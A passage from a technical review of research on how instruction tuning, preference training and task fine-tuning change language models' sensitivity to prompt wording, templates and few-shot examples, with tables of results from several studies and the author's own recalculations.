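where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in yⱼ. Averaging ψ over all the questions in a dataset gives the model's POSIX value. Suppose a model answers "B" to one prompt, with probability 0.6, and "C" to an equivalent prompt, with probability 0.5. If "B" has probability 0.3 under the second prompt and "C" has probability 0.25 under the first, each answer is half as likely under the other prompt. The index is then log 2, or 0.69. It would be 0 if the probabilities hadn't changed.

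The next table gives the index for four base models and their chat or instruct versions, with the base model first. Each question had 20 templates and 20 paraphrases. Alpaca is a set of open-ended instructions.

| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
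| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

The tuned version was steadier in six of eight comparisons when the template changed, but less steady in seven of eight when the wording changed. This greater sensitivity to wording may not be a defect, because an assistant should respond to small differences in what a request says. The index may also exaggerate this sensitivity. If tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses, a response that differs by a few words can become very unlikely under the other prompt, even if both responses are equally good.

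Comparing released models can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) adds that lower sensitivity in a tuned model doesn't by itself show how tuning changed the model. *POSIX* isolates instruction tuning by training Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on FLAN alone, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. On MMLU templates, the index fell from 1.12 to 0.23 for Llama and from 1.22 to 0.67 for Mistral, well below the values for the released chat versions. *POSIX* suggests this is because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions and many templates. However, the same training made both models more sensitive to typos in the questions.

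The comparison also depends on the prompting strategy. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the base Mistral's index on MMLU templates from 1.22 to 0.20, but cut the instruct version's only from 1.46 to 1.39. Llama-2's chat version was less sensitive than its base model both with and without an example.

### Training the same models in 35 ways

The same team then tested whether the usual objective of instruction tuning contributes to sensitivity. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, started from the fact that developers normally compute the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, only on the response. The model learns to predict the response from the prompt, but gets no training on predicting the prompt itself. Chatterjee and colleagues gave each part its own weight:

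loss = −[λₚ Σ log P(prompt token) + λᵣ Σ log P(response token)] ÷ n

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier tokens, and n is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Conventional tuning sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. Setting both to 1 treats the prompt and response alike, as in pretraining. Suppose the log probabilities add up to −8 over a four-token prompt and −1 over a two-token response. The conventional loss is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. With both weights at 0.5, the loss is (4 + 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.75, and most of it comes from the prompt.

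They varied each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and left out the case where both are 0, which gives 35 settings. They trained 525 models by applying every setting to each combination of five base models (Llama-3-8B, two smaller Llama-3.2 models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B) and three instruction datasets. The datasets were LIMA (1,000 carefully chosen examples), a cleaned version of Alpaca (52,000 examples) and a sample of Tulu 2's training data (150,000 examples).

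They then computed POSIX on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts. Conventional tuning gave the least sensitive model in 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence against conventional tuning than it sounds, because there were 35 settings. If all were equally good, each would come first in fewer than one combination on average.

Chatterjee and colleagues report that conventional tuning often made a model more sensitive than its untuned base version, and did so for Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Their comparison holds the base model, the test prompts and the rest of the training procedure fixed, unlike a comparison of released models.

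Sensitivity also fell consistently as the response weight was lowered. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that a high weight leads a model to memorise patterns in the responses. They also found that after conventional tuning, the model assigned lower probability to the prompts, which they think could weaken its understanding of instructions. But lowering the weight may also reduce sensitivity just because the model is trained less strongly. When λₚ is 0, reducing λᵣ shrinks the whole loss, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The model would then stay closer to its base version, which was often less sensitive. Many optimizers largely cancel out this rescaling, so this effect could explain only part of the trend.

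The choice of test prompts limits what the experiment shows. They were all open-ended requests, on which the earlier comparison had also found tuned models more sensitive to rewording, so the results don't contradict the finding that tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in the template of a multiple-choice question. The test prompts also came from the same collection as one of the training datasets, so some models may have already seen the original versions.

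Chatterjee and colleagues then trained all 525 models with DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. With the best weights for each combination, the average benchmark score was 8% higher, in relative terms, than with conventional tuning followed by DPO. Because they chose those weights after seeing the scores, the gain on new benchmarks would probably be smaller.

No POSIX values were reported for these runs after DPO, so they don't show whether preference training raised or lowered sensitivity. Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 45.5 after conventional tuning on LIMA to 28.9 after DPO, so its behaviour must have changed a great deal, and it isn't safe to assume that its sensitivity stayed the same.

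### Why the effect of DPO depends on its data

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tracked a related kind of sensitivity through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They gave models a passage and a question and studied which features of the passage made a model more likely to answer from it. In two of their three datasets, the passage contradicted well-known facts, so a model could give the expected answer only by using the passage.

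They measured sensitivity with AUROC. This is the probability that a feature, such as passage length, is higher for a random question that the model answered from the passage than for a random question that it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the feature doesn't predict whether the model uses the passage.

SFT led all four models, from the Llama and OLMo families, to favour passages that were shorter, more fluent and closer in vocabulary to the question. (The paper's abstract lists "high length" among the favoured features, but the results show the reverse.) In Llama-3.2-1B, which was followed step by step, these preferences grew without any gain in accuracy.

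DPO returned Llama-3.2-1B's preferences to about their level before SFT, but it strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for passages that shared words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference data. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, even if the dataset's builders never intended it. In the larger model's data, the average word overlap with the question was 0.192 for preferred responses and 0.161 for rejected ones. In the smaller model's data, the averages were 0.158 and 0.150, so DPO had a much smaller difference to amplify.

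This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and earlier training, and the researchers didn't swap the datasets to test it. The pattern was less consistent on the third dataset, in which models checked claims against evidence. Reinforcement learning after DPO mostly kept the direction DPO had set.

The features in this study belong to a prompt's content, not its format, but the explanation suggests why preference training may do little for format sensitivity. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so its separators and layout are the same for both. For the same reason, average question length was identical for preferred and rejected responses in both datasets. Ordinary preference data therefore doesn't directly reward a model for giving the same answer when the format changes, and any improvement would be a side effect.

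### Losing sensitivity that a model needs

A model can become less sensitive to its prompt by ignoring instructions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested whether a prompt could still steer them to the other side. Each question described an everyday decision with a reasonable action for each side. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to.

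The researchers used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama-3.1. With all three methods, models that had been easy to steer became harder to steer as training continued, even on topics left out of training. By the end of SFT, Llama-3.1 followed instructions to take both sides on almost none of the test questions. In DPO and reinforcement learning, models lost more steerability when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Models lost steerability later when they wrote free-form answers instead of choosing an option.

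Usually the models could no longer tell which action matched the side they were asked to take. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1 only to recognise which action belonged to which side. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference when the prompt named no side. The recognition questions closely resembled the steering prompts, so some of that recovery may come from training on similar text.

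This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training combines many aims, so the results probably overstate the effect on a typical chat model. But they show a problem with measuring sensitivity only by whether answers change. The final Llama-3.1 would score as extremely stable on such a measure because it gave much the same answer whatever the prompt asked for. A fair test of robustness also needs prompts that should change the answer.

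### Does post-training change which prompting strategy works best?

No published study appears to rank few-shot, zero-shot and direct prompts on the same model before SFT, after SFT and after preference training, although the necessary models are public. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) runs 13 checkpoints, including OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models from each stage, on the same set of prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints and stops some of them from reasoning by starting their replies with an empty reasoning block, which would also get direct answers. But the first study measures how much models tend to agree with users and the second measures how varied their outputs are, not how well different prompting strategies work.

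*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts base models with three examples because they tend to be unstable when asked a question directly. This instability makes it harder to test whether tuning reduces sensitivity, because researchers who give examples only to the base model change both the prompting strategy and the training stage.

The closest evidence comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the Allen Institute's open post-training recipe. The developers tried two prompts on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems in 56 categories, while choosing how to prompt models in their evaluations. One prompt contained few-shot examples in the style used for base models, and the other asked for reasoning. SimPO, in the last row, is a form of preference training related to DPO.

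| Model | Few-shot examples | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruct version | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 2 tuning | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 2 tuning with DPO | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Google's instruct version | 18.0 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct version with SimPO | 19.3 | 45.3 |

The three Llama models share a base model, but the chain-of-thought prompt scored much higher than the other prompt on Meta's version and lower on both Tulu 2 versions. Post-training can therefore determine which of two prompts works better. But preference training didn't reverse the order in either family, though it halved the gap between the two prompts on Tulu 2. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the order reversed after SimPO, but the prompts were only about a point apart before and after.

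These results don't isolate the effect of examples. The chain-of-thought prompt also described the answer format and showed three sample answers for each category. Its developers had refined it by looking at outputs from similar models. The results don't include the untuned Llama or Gemma, so they can't show what SFT changed.

Other experiments suggest that, even before post-training, models differ in whether they do better with few-shot or zero-shot prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% with a zero-shot prompt, mostly because a program could not extract an answer from its replies, and 18.7% with four worked examples. Qwen3-14B scored 72% with a different zero-shot prompt but only 52.3% with the same four examples.

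They also found large differences between zero-shot prompts in models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in its training and 54.3% with one that asked for the answer in a box. Qwen3-14B, which they had trained with the boxed prompt, scored about 87% with that prompt and 58.3% with Olmo's. Without scores for the base models under both prompts, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning created these gaps or left existing ones in place.

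The models could do better than their low scores suggest. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opening of Olmo-3-32B's reply, little more than a paragraph break, its score with the boxed prompt rose from 54.3% to 92.4%. In the smaller Olmo-3-7B base model, starting the reply with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised accuracy from 42% to 78%. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late phase of that model's base training, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The fully post-trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct already scored 92.1% and gained only 1.6 points from a similar opening. Post-training may therefore shrink the advantage of chain-of-thought prompts by making the model reason whether or not the prompt asks for it.

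Of the post-training stages, SFT seems most likely to change how well examples and instructions work, though there is little evidence. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues found that internal representations of instructions worked better after SFT, though they improved again after DPO. Neither study compared the accuracy of different prompting strategies. Together with the Tulu results, they support the claim that post-training can change which strategy works best for a given model, but not that it makes the same strategy best for every task.

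## Does fine-tuning on the task itself remove the sensitivity?

Fine-tuning a model on a single task usually makes its score on that task depend less on how the instruction is worded. Some dependence generally remains, and the training can make the score depend on other features of the prompt, such as the absence of solved examples.

To test this, some researchers fine-tune a model with one prompt and test it with others, which shows whether the skill carries over to new prompts. Others fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each prompt and test it with that same prompt, which shows whether training makes up for a poor choice of prompt.

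### One training instruction, ten test instructions

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi compared models before and after fine-tuning. The task was to rank passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries and text passages. For each test query, a keyword search supplied 100 candidates, and the model ranked them by log P("Relevant") − log P("Irrelevant").

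Choi scored the rankings with nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a model for putting relevant passages near the top. In its usual form, the calculation starts with

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to 10

where relᵢ is the relevance grade of the passage in position i. Dividing by the highest DCG that any ordering could reach gives nDCG. Suppose only two passages are relevant, both with grade 1, and the model puts them first and third. The DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best ordering, with the two passages first and second, gives 1.63, so the nDCG is 0.92.

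Choi trained the released Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small extra matrices. Each training run used one fixed instruction. Instruction A asked whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B added a long definition and told the model to reject passages that only share the query's topic. Choi then tested every model on the same ten paraphrases of the task, none identical to a training instruction. Sensitivity, S, is the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten paraphrases, averaged over three training runs.

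| Model | Training instruction | Mean nDCG@10 | S | Change in S (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.3745 | 0.0905 | |
| | A | 0.5244 | 0.0265 | −0.0640 (−0.0846 to −0.0418) |
| | B | 0.5015 | 0.0299 | −0.0607 (−0.0781 to −0.0407) |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.6383 | 0.0332 | |
| | A | 0.7240 | 0.0143 | −0.0189 (−0.0339 to −0.0072) |
| | B | 0.7096 | 0.0152 | −0.0180 (−0.0322 to −0.0051) |
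| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.7096 | 0.0126 | |
| | A | 0.7405 | 0.0086 | −0.0039 (−0.0151 to +0.0032) |
| | B | 0.7293 | 0.0189 | +0.0063 (−0.0073 to +0.0166) |

Training reduced sensitivity by more than half in the two smaller models, whichever instruction they were trained with. After training with instruction A, each model's lowest score on any test instruction was higher than its highest before training. But some sensitivity remained, with the smallest model's scores ranging from 0.480 to 0.555, compared with 0.200 to 0.475 before training.

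The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly steady before training, and neither training with A nor training with B changed its S by an amount distinguishable from zero. But S was 0.0103 higher after training with B than with A (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it was higher in all three runs. With the shortest test instruction, the model trained with B scored 0.690 on average, slightly below its score of 0.702 before training.

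A third training instruction, C, gave nearly the same difference from A, at 0.0106 (0.0025 to 0.0173). This adds less confirmation than an independent comparison would, because both comparisons use the same three models trained with A, and both differences would appear if those models happened to be unusually steady. Alternatively, the models trained with A may have had an easier test, because B and C set a strict standard for relevance, while the two test instructions that Choi quotes, like A, only require that the passage answer the query.

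Results from other models of similar size are inconclusive. In Gemma-2-9B, S fell from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with A and 0.0083 with B. The difference was in the same direction as in Qwen3-8B, but its interval, −0.0013 to 0.0086, includes zero. In Mistral-7B, S barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with A and 0.0155 with B. All these intervals account only for the choice of search queries, so a different set of ten paraphrases could change the results by more than the intervals indicate.

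### A smaller spread in a different order

A lower S doesn't show whether the instruction that worked best before training still works best afterwards. Choi doesn't compare the instruction rankings before and after training, so the correlations below are new calculations from the published scores.

Spearman's correlation for n items without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is an item's rank in one order minus its rank in the other. The table shows the ten instructions for Qwen3-4B, before training and after training with instruction A.

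| Test instruction | Score before (rank) | Score after (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6535 (3) | 0.7174 (8) | 25 |
| 2 | 0.6382 (6) | 0.7034 (9) | 9 |
| 3 | 0.6393 (5) | 0.6991 (10) | 25 |
| 4 | 0.6528 (4) | 0.7305 (4) | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6351 (8) | 0.7411 (1) | 49 |
| 6 | 0.5684 (10) | 0.7211 (7) | 9 |
| 7 | 0.6041 (9) | 0.7335 (3) | 36 |
| 8 | 0.6639 (2) | 0.7276 (6) | 16 |
| 9 | 0.6372 (7) | 0.7283 (5) | 4 |
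| 10 | 0.6907 (1) | 0.7376 (2) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 174, so ρ = 1 − 1,044/990 = −0.05. Sensitivity had more than halved, but the new order was almost unrelated to the old one. The same calculation gives ρ = 0.62 for the 1.7-billion model and 0.53 for the 8-billion model. With training instruction B, ρ is 0.59, 0.19 and 0.45 from the smallest model to the largest.

Ten instructions give only weak evidence for these correlations. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of them does. The approximate 95% intervals are 0 to 0.9 for the smallest model and −0.7 to 0.6 for the middle one, so the data don't show that the correlation differs between the two models.

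There is some evidence that the new order is real, though. If training had only brought the scores so close together that chance decided their order, models trained with A and with B should have ended up with different orders. Instead, their orders correlate at 0.90 for the smallest model, 0.95 at 4 billion parameters and 0.75 for the largest. The two sets of models shared training data and test queries, which would increase the agreement, but the untrained model's order of the instructions was quite different on the same test queries.

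A change in how the instructions rank matters less when the spread between them is small. With the 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the instruction that was best before training would have lost only 0.0035 afterwards, while keeping the third-best would have lost 0.024.

### When two scoring methods disagree

Choi also trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopper's search, using data from Amazon. Choi tested each model with ten instructions, including the one used to train it, and scored it both by the word it wrote and by which of the two labels had the higher probability. The table gives S, here the standard deviation of accuracy.

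| Scoring | Before training | Trained with instruction 1 | Trained with instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Label probabilities | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training seems to increase sensitivity if one scores the written answers, but not if one compares probabilities. Failed parsing, a common cause of misleading sensitivity scores, can't explain this difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. Average accuracy was also almost the same under both methods, rising from about 66% to 67%.

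Chance might explain it, since all six values lie between 0.012 and 0.017 and Choi calculated confidence intervals only for the passage-ranking test. Either way, a researcher who had used just one method would have reached a different conclusion about whether training helped.

The individual scores show that much of the gain was specific to the instruction used in training. With written answers, training with instruction 1 raised accuracy on that instruction by 5.5 points and on the other nine by an average of 1.1. Training with instruction 10 raised accuracy by 3.1 points on that instruction and 1.2 on the rest.

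### Overfitting to the training prompt

A model overfits to its training prompt if what it learns works mainly with that prompt. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA on reasoning and reading tasks, using one human-written prompt per task, and tested it with prompts it hadn't seen. Averaged over five tests, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 81.9%. The standard deviation across prompts fell on every test, and its average fell from 8.4 points to 4.8. These results are milder than the paper's claim that training with a fixed prompt "significantly undermines" robustness to other prompts.

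The remaining sensitivity was still substantial. On Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the standard deviation fell from 11.8 points to 8.0 after training. The choice of training prompt also mattered. Training with the human-written prompt gave an average of 78.2% on the same test, while training with the prompt that had the highest accuracy on the training data gave only 66.8%. Wei and colleagues report much smaller variation when they trained on many prompts, so their complaint about fixed prompts is justified when the comparison is with training on many prompts, but not when it is with leaving the model untrained.

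Overfitting is far more severe when a new prompt changes what the model has to write. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Qwen and Llama models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the training answers contained only the move. Qwen then solved 98% of new puzzles with the same move names, but none when the instructions renamed the moves as letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols.

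To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave the models the renamed instructions but had the game accept only the old names. Qwen now solved 93% of the puzzles, and Llama 90%. The models could still play but were ignoring the part of the prompt that explained how to answer. Lin and colleagues argue that the models learned to ignore this part because it never changed during training.

Renaming the moves isn't a paraphrase, since it changes which answers are correct. But the same mechanism could explain why fine-tuning makes models steadier when only the wording changes. A model that ignores its instruction looks stable, as in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, and this would produce the fall in S that Choi measured. Choi doesn't identify a mechanism, and the ten paraphrases can't distinguish a model that understands all of them from one that ignores them. Adding an instruction that reverses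 the two labels would distinguish the two.

Training on written reasoning reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it. When the training answers included reasoning steps, Qwen solved 73% of puzzles with letters for moves and 80% with numbers, but only 22% with arbitrary symbols. Reinforcement learning after brief supervised fine-tuning gave 76%, 69% and 55%, respectively. The result also depends on the task. In a card game where the prompt sets the value of the face cards, changing that value after answer-only training cut Qwen's success from 61% to about 24% and Llama's from 71% to zero.

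This overfitting can begin early. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained Google's mT5 model to answer "True" or "False" on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each prompt contained a solved trivia question. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to requests for a German translation were "True" or "False".

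Wang and colleagues then checked what the model was learning at each point in training. They shuffled the RTE labels, so that the answers kept the right form but no longer depended on the text, and compared the weight changes this data would produce with those from the real data. The two pointed in almost the same direction at the start of training, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity fell to about 0.2 by step 400. The model learned the form of the answer before the task itself, so a short training run may teach it more about the format than about the task.

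### Training without examples, testing with them

Fine-tuning can also change which prompting strategy works best, because developers usually train on zero-shot prompts. The first reports came from work on turning questions into database queries. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) found that fine-tuned Llama models failed to learn from examples in the prompt. In *Open-SQL Framework* (2024), a fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 38.0 with a zero-shot prompt, 36.0 with one random example and about 30 with three. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency on several other tasks, where Llama-2-7B generally improved with more examples before fine-tuning but afterwards often did worse with examples than without.

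A mismatch between the training and test prompts is the likely cause of the sensitivity that remains after fine-tuning. When *DB-GPT-Hub* (2024) put one, three or five examples into the training prompts of Qwen-7B, the model did notably better on few-shot tests than a version trained without examples. It gained little on zero-shot tests, where the prompts had no examples but its training prompts did.

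In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) report the clearest reversal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with zero-shot prompts on 1,000 MMLU humanities questions, using answers that included reasoning. They then tested it on four groups of subjects, both with no examples in the prompt and with seven.

| Subjects | Before: zero-shot | Before: seven-shot | After: zero-shot | After: seven-shot |
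|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 63.6% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Social sciences | 70.1% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| Science and technology | 70.7% | 71.8% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Other | 63.5% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |

Before training, seven-shot prompts scored highest in every group, but afterwards zero-shot prompts did. Several of these gaps are too small to mean much alone, since the test had only 1,000 questions. Lee and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot humanities score, which favours zero-shot prompts after training. But in the humanities, seven-shot prompts went from 6.5 points ahead of zero-shot prompts to 3.2 points behind, a change of almost 10 points.

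They explain the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has a single attention layer, without the nonlinear step that real transformers use, and it has to predict y = θᵀx + noise, where x is a list of d numbers and θ is a hidden list of weights that defines the task. Pretraining covers many tasks, so the model learns to work out θ from the examples in its prompt. Without examples it has nothing to go on and predicts zero. If σ² is the variance of the noise and Σ the covariance of the inputs, the average squared errors on a task θ₀ are

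zero-shot: σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀, many-shot: σ²

Fine-tuning the whole layer on zero-shot prompts for that task exactly swaps the zero-shot and many-shot errors. For example, with σ² = 0.1 and θ₀ᵀΣθ₀ = 1, the zero-shot error falls from 1.1 to 0.1 and the many-shot error rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The model now stores θ₀ in its weights. The part of the layer that compared the new input with the examples shrinks to zero because the training prompts didn't require it.

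That suggests freezing the query and key matrices, which do the comparing, and training only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. In the simple model with d = 5, this gives a zero-shot error of 0.32 and a many-shot error of 0.11, so both prompts work reasonably well. In Qwen, training only the value matrix raised the zero-shot humanities score to 70.2% and lowered the seven-shot score to 67.8%. The seven-shot loss was smaller than with full training, but zero-shot prompts still scored higher. Real transformers have many nonlinear layers, so the theory shows how such a reversal can happen but doesn't predict its size.

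The test prompt can also affect comparisons between fine-tuned models. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on familiar facts with models fine-tuned on unfamiliar ones. The latter tend to answer less accurately, but few-shot or chain-of-thought test prompts substantially narrowed that gap and sometimes reversed it.

### A separate model for each prompt

Prompt wording matters much less for the trained task when a separate model is fine-tuned on each prompt. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and Qwen3 models on one task and then on a second, using either the second task's original prompt or one of 20 paraphrases. The models scored nearly the same on the second task when each was tested with its own training prompt.

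The paraphrases had large effects on other tasks. One experiment trained Llama-2-7B-chat to summarise Amazon reviews, using two almost identical paraphrases of the prompt in separate runs. Compared with training on the original prompt, one paraphrase lowered the model's score on a task it had learned earlier by 65%, while the other raised it by 91%. On a task the model had never trained on, the first lowered the score by 55% and the second raised it by 52%. Prompts that preserved performance on the old task usually helped on new ones too. The best predictor of a good training prompt was a low loss before training, meaning that the model already gave the desired answers a fairly high probability. Shi and colleagues suggest that such a prompt uses abilities the model already has, so training needs to change the model less.

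In a chess experiment with GPT-3.5 from the winter of 2023–24, fine-tuning on the task did not remove a difference between prompt formats. Each prompt described a game in progress and asked for the next move. Some prompts gave the whole game as one block of standard chess notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6", with varying instructions around it. Others split the game into chat messages, with the user's moves alternating with the assistant's. The main measure was how often the model proposed an illegal move. Before fine-tuning, this rate ranged from about 5% to a little over 25% among the prompts that reliably produced output in the form of a move.

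The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each prompt, using the same training data. Among the block prompts, differences in wording largely stopped affecting the results, and the copies often chose the same moves. The copies trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves and agreed less with one another. The two layouts formed separate clusters in the rate of illegal moves, but the gap in move quality, as judged by a chess program, was less clear.

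Commenters objected that this did not show a general limit of fine-tuning. One suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a very light form of LoRA, too weak to teach a new layout. The training was strong enough to make the block prompts converge, and rank-8 LoRA, also quite light, reduced sensitivity to wording in Choi's smaller models. But learning to follow a game across separate messages may be harder than learning to ignore a change of wording. Training all the weights of an open model on both layouts would test the objection.

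Another objection was that the experimenters may have used too little data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiments with long reasoning traces, performance on tasks outside the training data fell and then recovered during training, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a failure to generalise. The chess gap might also close with more training. Plotting the illegal-move rate of both layouts against the amount of data would show whether it does. A single bad training run is a less convincing explanation, because all the copies trained on alternating messages ended up in the worse cluster.

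The commenters also pointed out that chess is an unusual task. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation and very few split across chat messages, so it may have been unable to use much of what it knew in the second layout. Results from the instruct version of GPT-3.5, which continues text instead of chatting, fit this explanation. Given an ordinary game record, it made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time without any fine-tuning, less often than any of the fine-tuned chat models. If this explanation is right, a gap between layouts is most likely to survive fine-tuning when a model learned a skill almost entirely in one of them. Most benchmark questions don't depend so heavily on a single notation, so the chess result is poor evidence that changing a separator or heading would leave a gap after fine-tuning.

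## Does training on many formats remove the sensitivity?

Training a model on many versions of a prompt usually makes its scores on that task vary less from prompt to prompt, even with prompts that were not in the training data. The benefit is smaller on new tasks, where large gaps in score between good and bad prompts remain.

### New prompts for a familiar task

Wei and colleagues found that training on one fixed prompt leaves a lot of variation, and they propose prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT) instead. Ten language models write candidate prompts for a task, and the researchers hold out one prompt in nine for testing. Training uses the ordinary loss, but the program picks a prompt at random, uses it for a set number of steps, then picks another.

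Compared with training on one human-written prompt, PAFT raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on unseen prompts from 81.9% to 87.6% and cut the standard deviation from 4.8 points to 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on Winogrande. But the same ten models wrote the training and test prompts, so the test prompts probably resemble the training prompts more than a user's own wording would.

Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025), in *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, tried test prompts that were less alike. The task was to label a table column by its contents, such as "Location" for a list of cities. They trained on three templates, then tested on one of those and two new templates, one plainly worded and the other full of chatty filler. The table shows results for the smallest model, FLAN-T5 Base, trained on 0.5% of the columns in the VizNet collection.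 Scores are weighted F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training | Familiar template | New plain template | New chatty template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.470 | 0.410 | 0.200 |
| Three templates | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.512 |

The three-template run also had three times as many training prompts, with different values sampled from each column, so the improvement can't be attributed to varied wording alone. In a fairer comparison on another collection, Meng and colleagues kept the number of prompts equal by giving the three-template model a third of the columns. In that comparison, the variation between templates for the largest FLAN model shrank from nearly 4 points to 2.3.

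The most extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B with all its weights trained. After training on one template, it lost an average of 58 points on the two new templates. Training on three templates raised its score on the plain new template to about the level of the familiar one. Its score on the chatty new template rose by 33 points but remained well below that level.

Asking for a different kind of answer changes a question more than rewording it does. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three paraphrases of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right. Training GLM4-9B on all four formats raised the share of test questions it solved in every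 format from 12.1% to 19.6%.

A control run suggests that the variety of formats mattered. When Liu and colleagues rewrote only a random 30% of the training questions in all four forms, the share rose to 17.0%. An equally large training set of multiple-choice prompts left the share at 12.1%, though it raised multiple-choice accuracy by more than 5 points.

Part of the improvement came from higher overall accuracy. Fill-in-the-blank was the model's hardest form, so a fairer measure is the share of questions solved in that form that it also solved in the other three. That share, calculated from the published scores, rose from 49% to 60% with full training and to 53% in the multiple-choice control. The test questions were new but had the same forms and subjects as the training questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of reasoning tasks, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending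 on the kind of question.

### A less favourable result on 52 tasks

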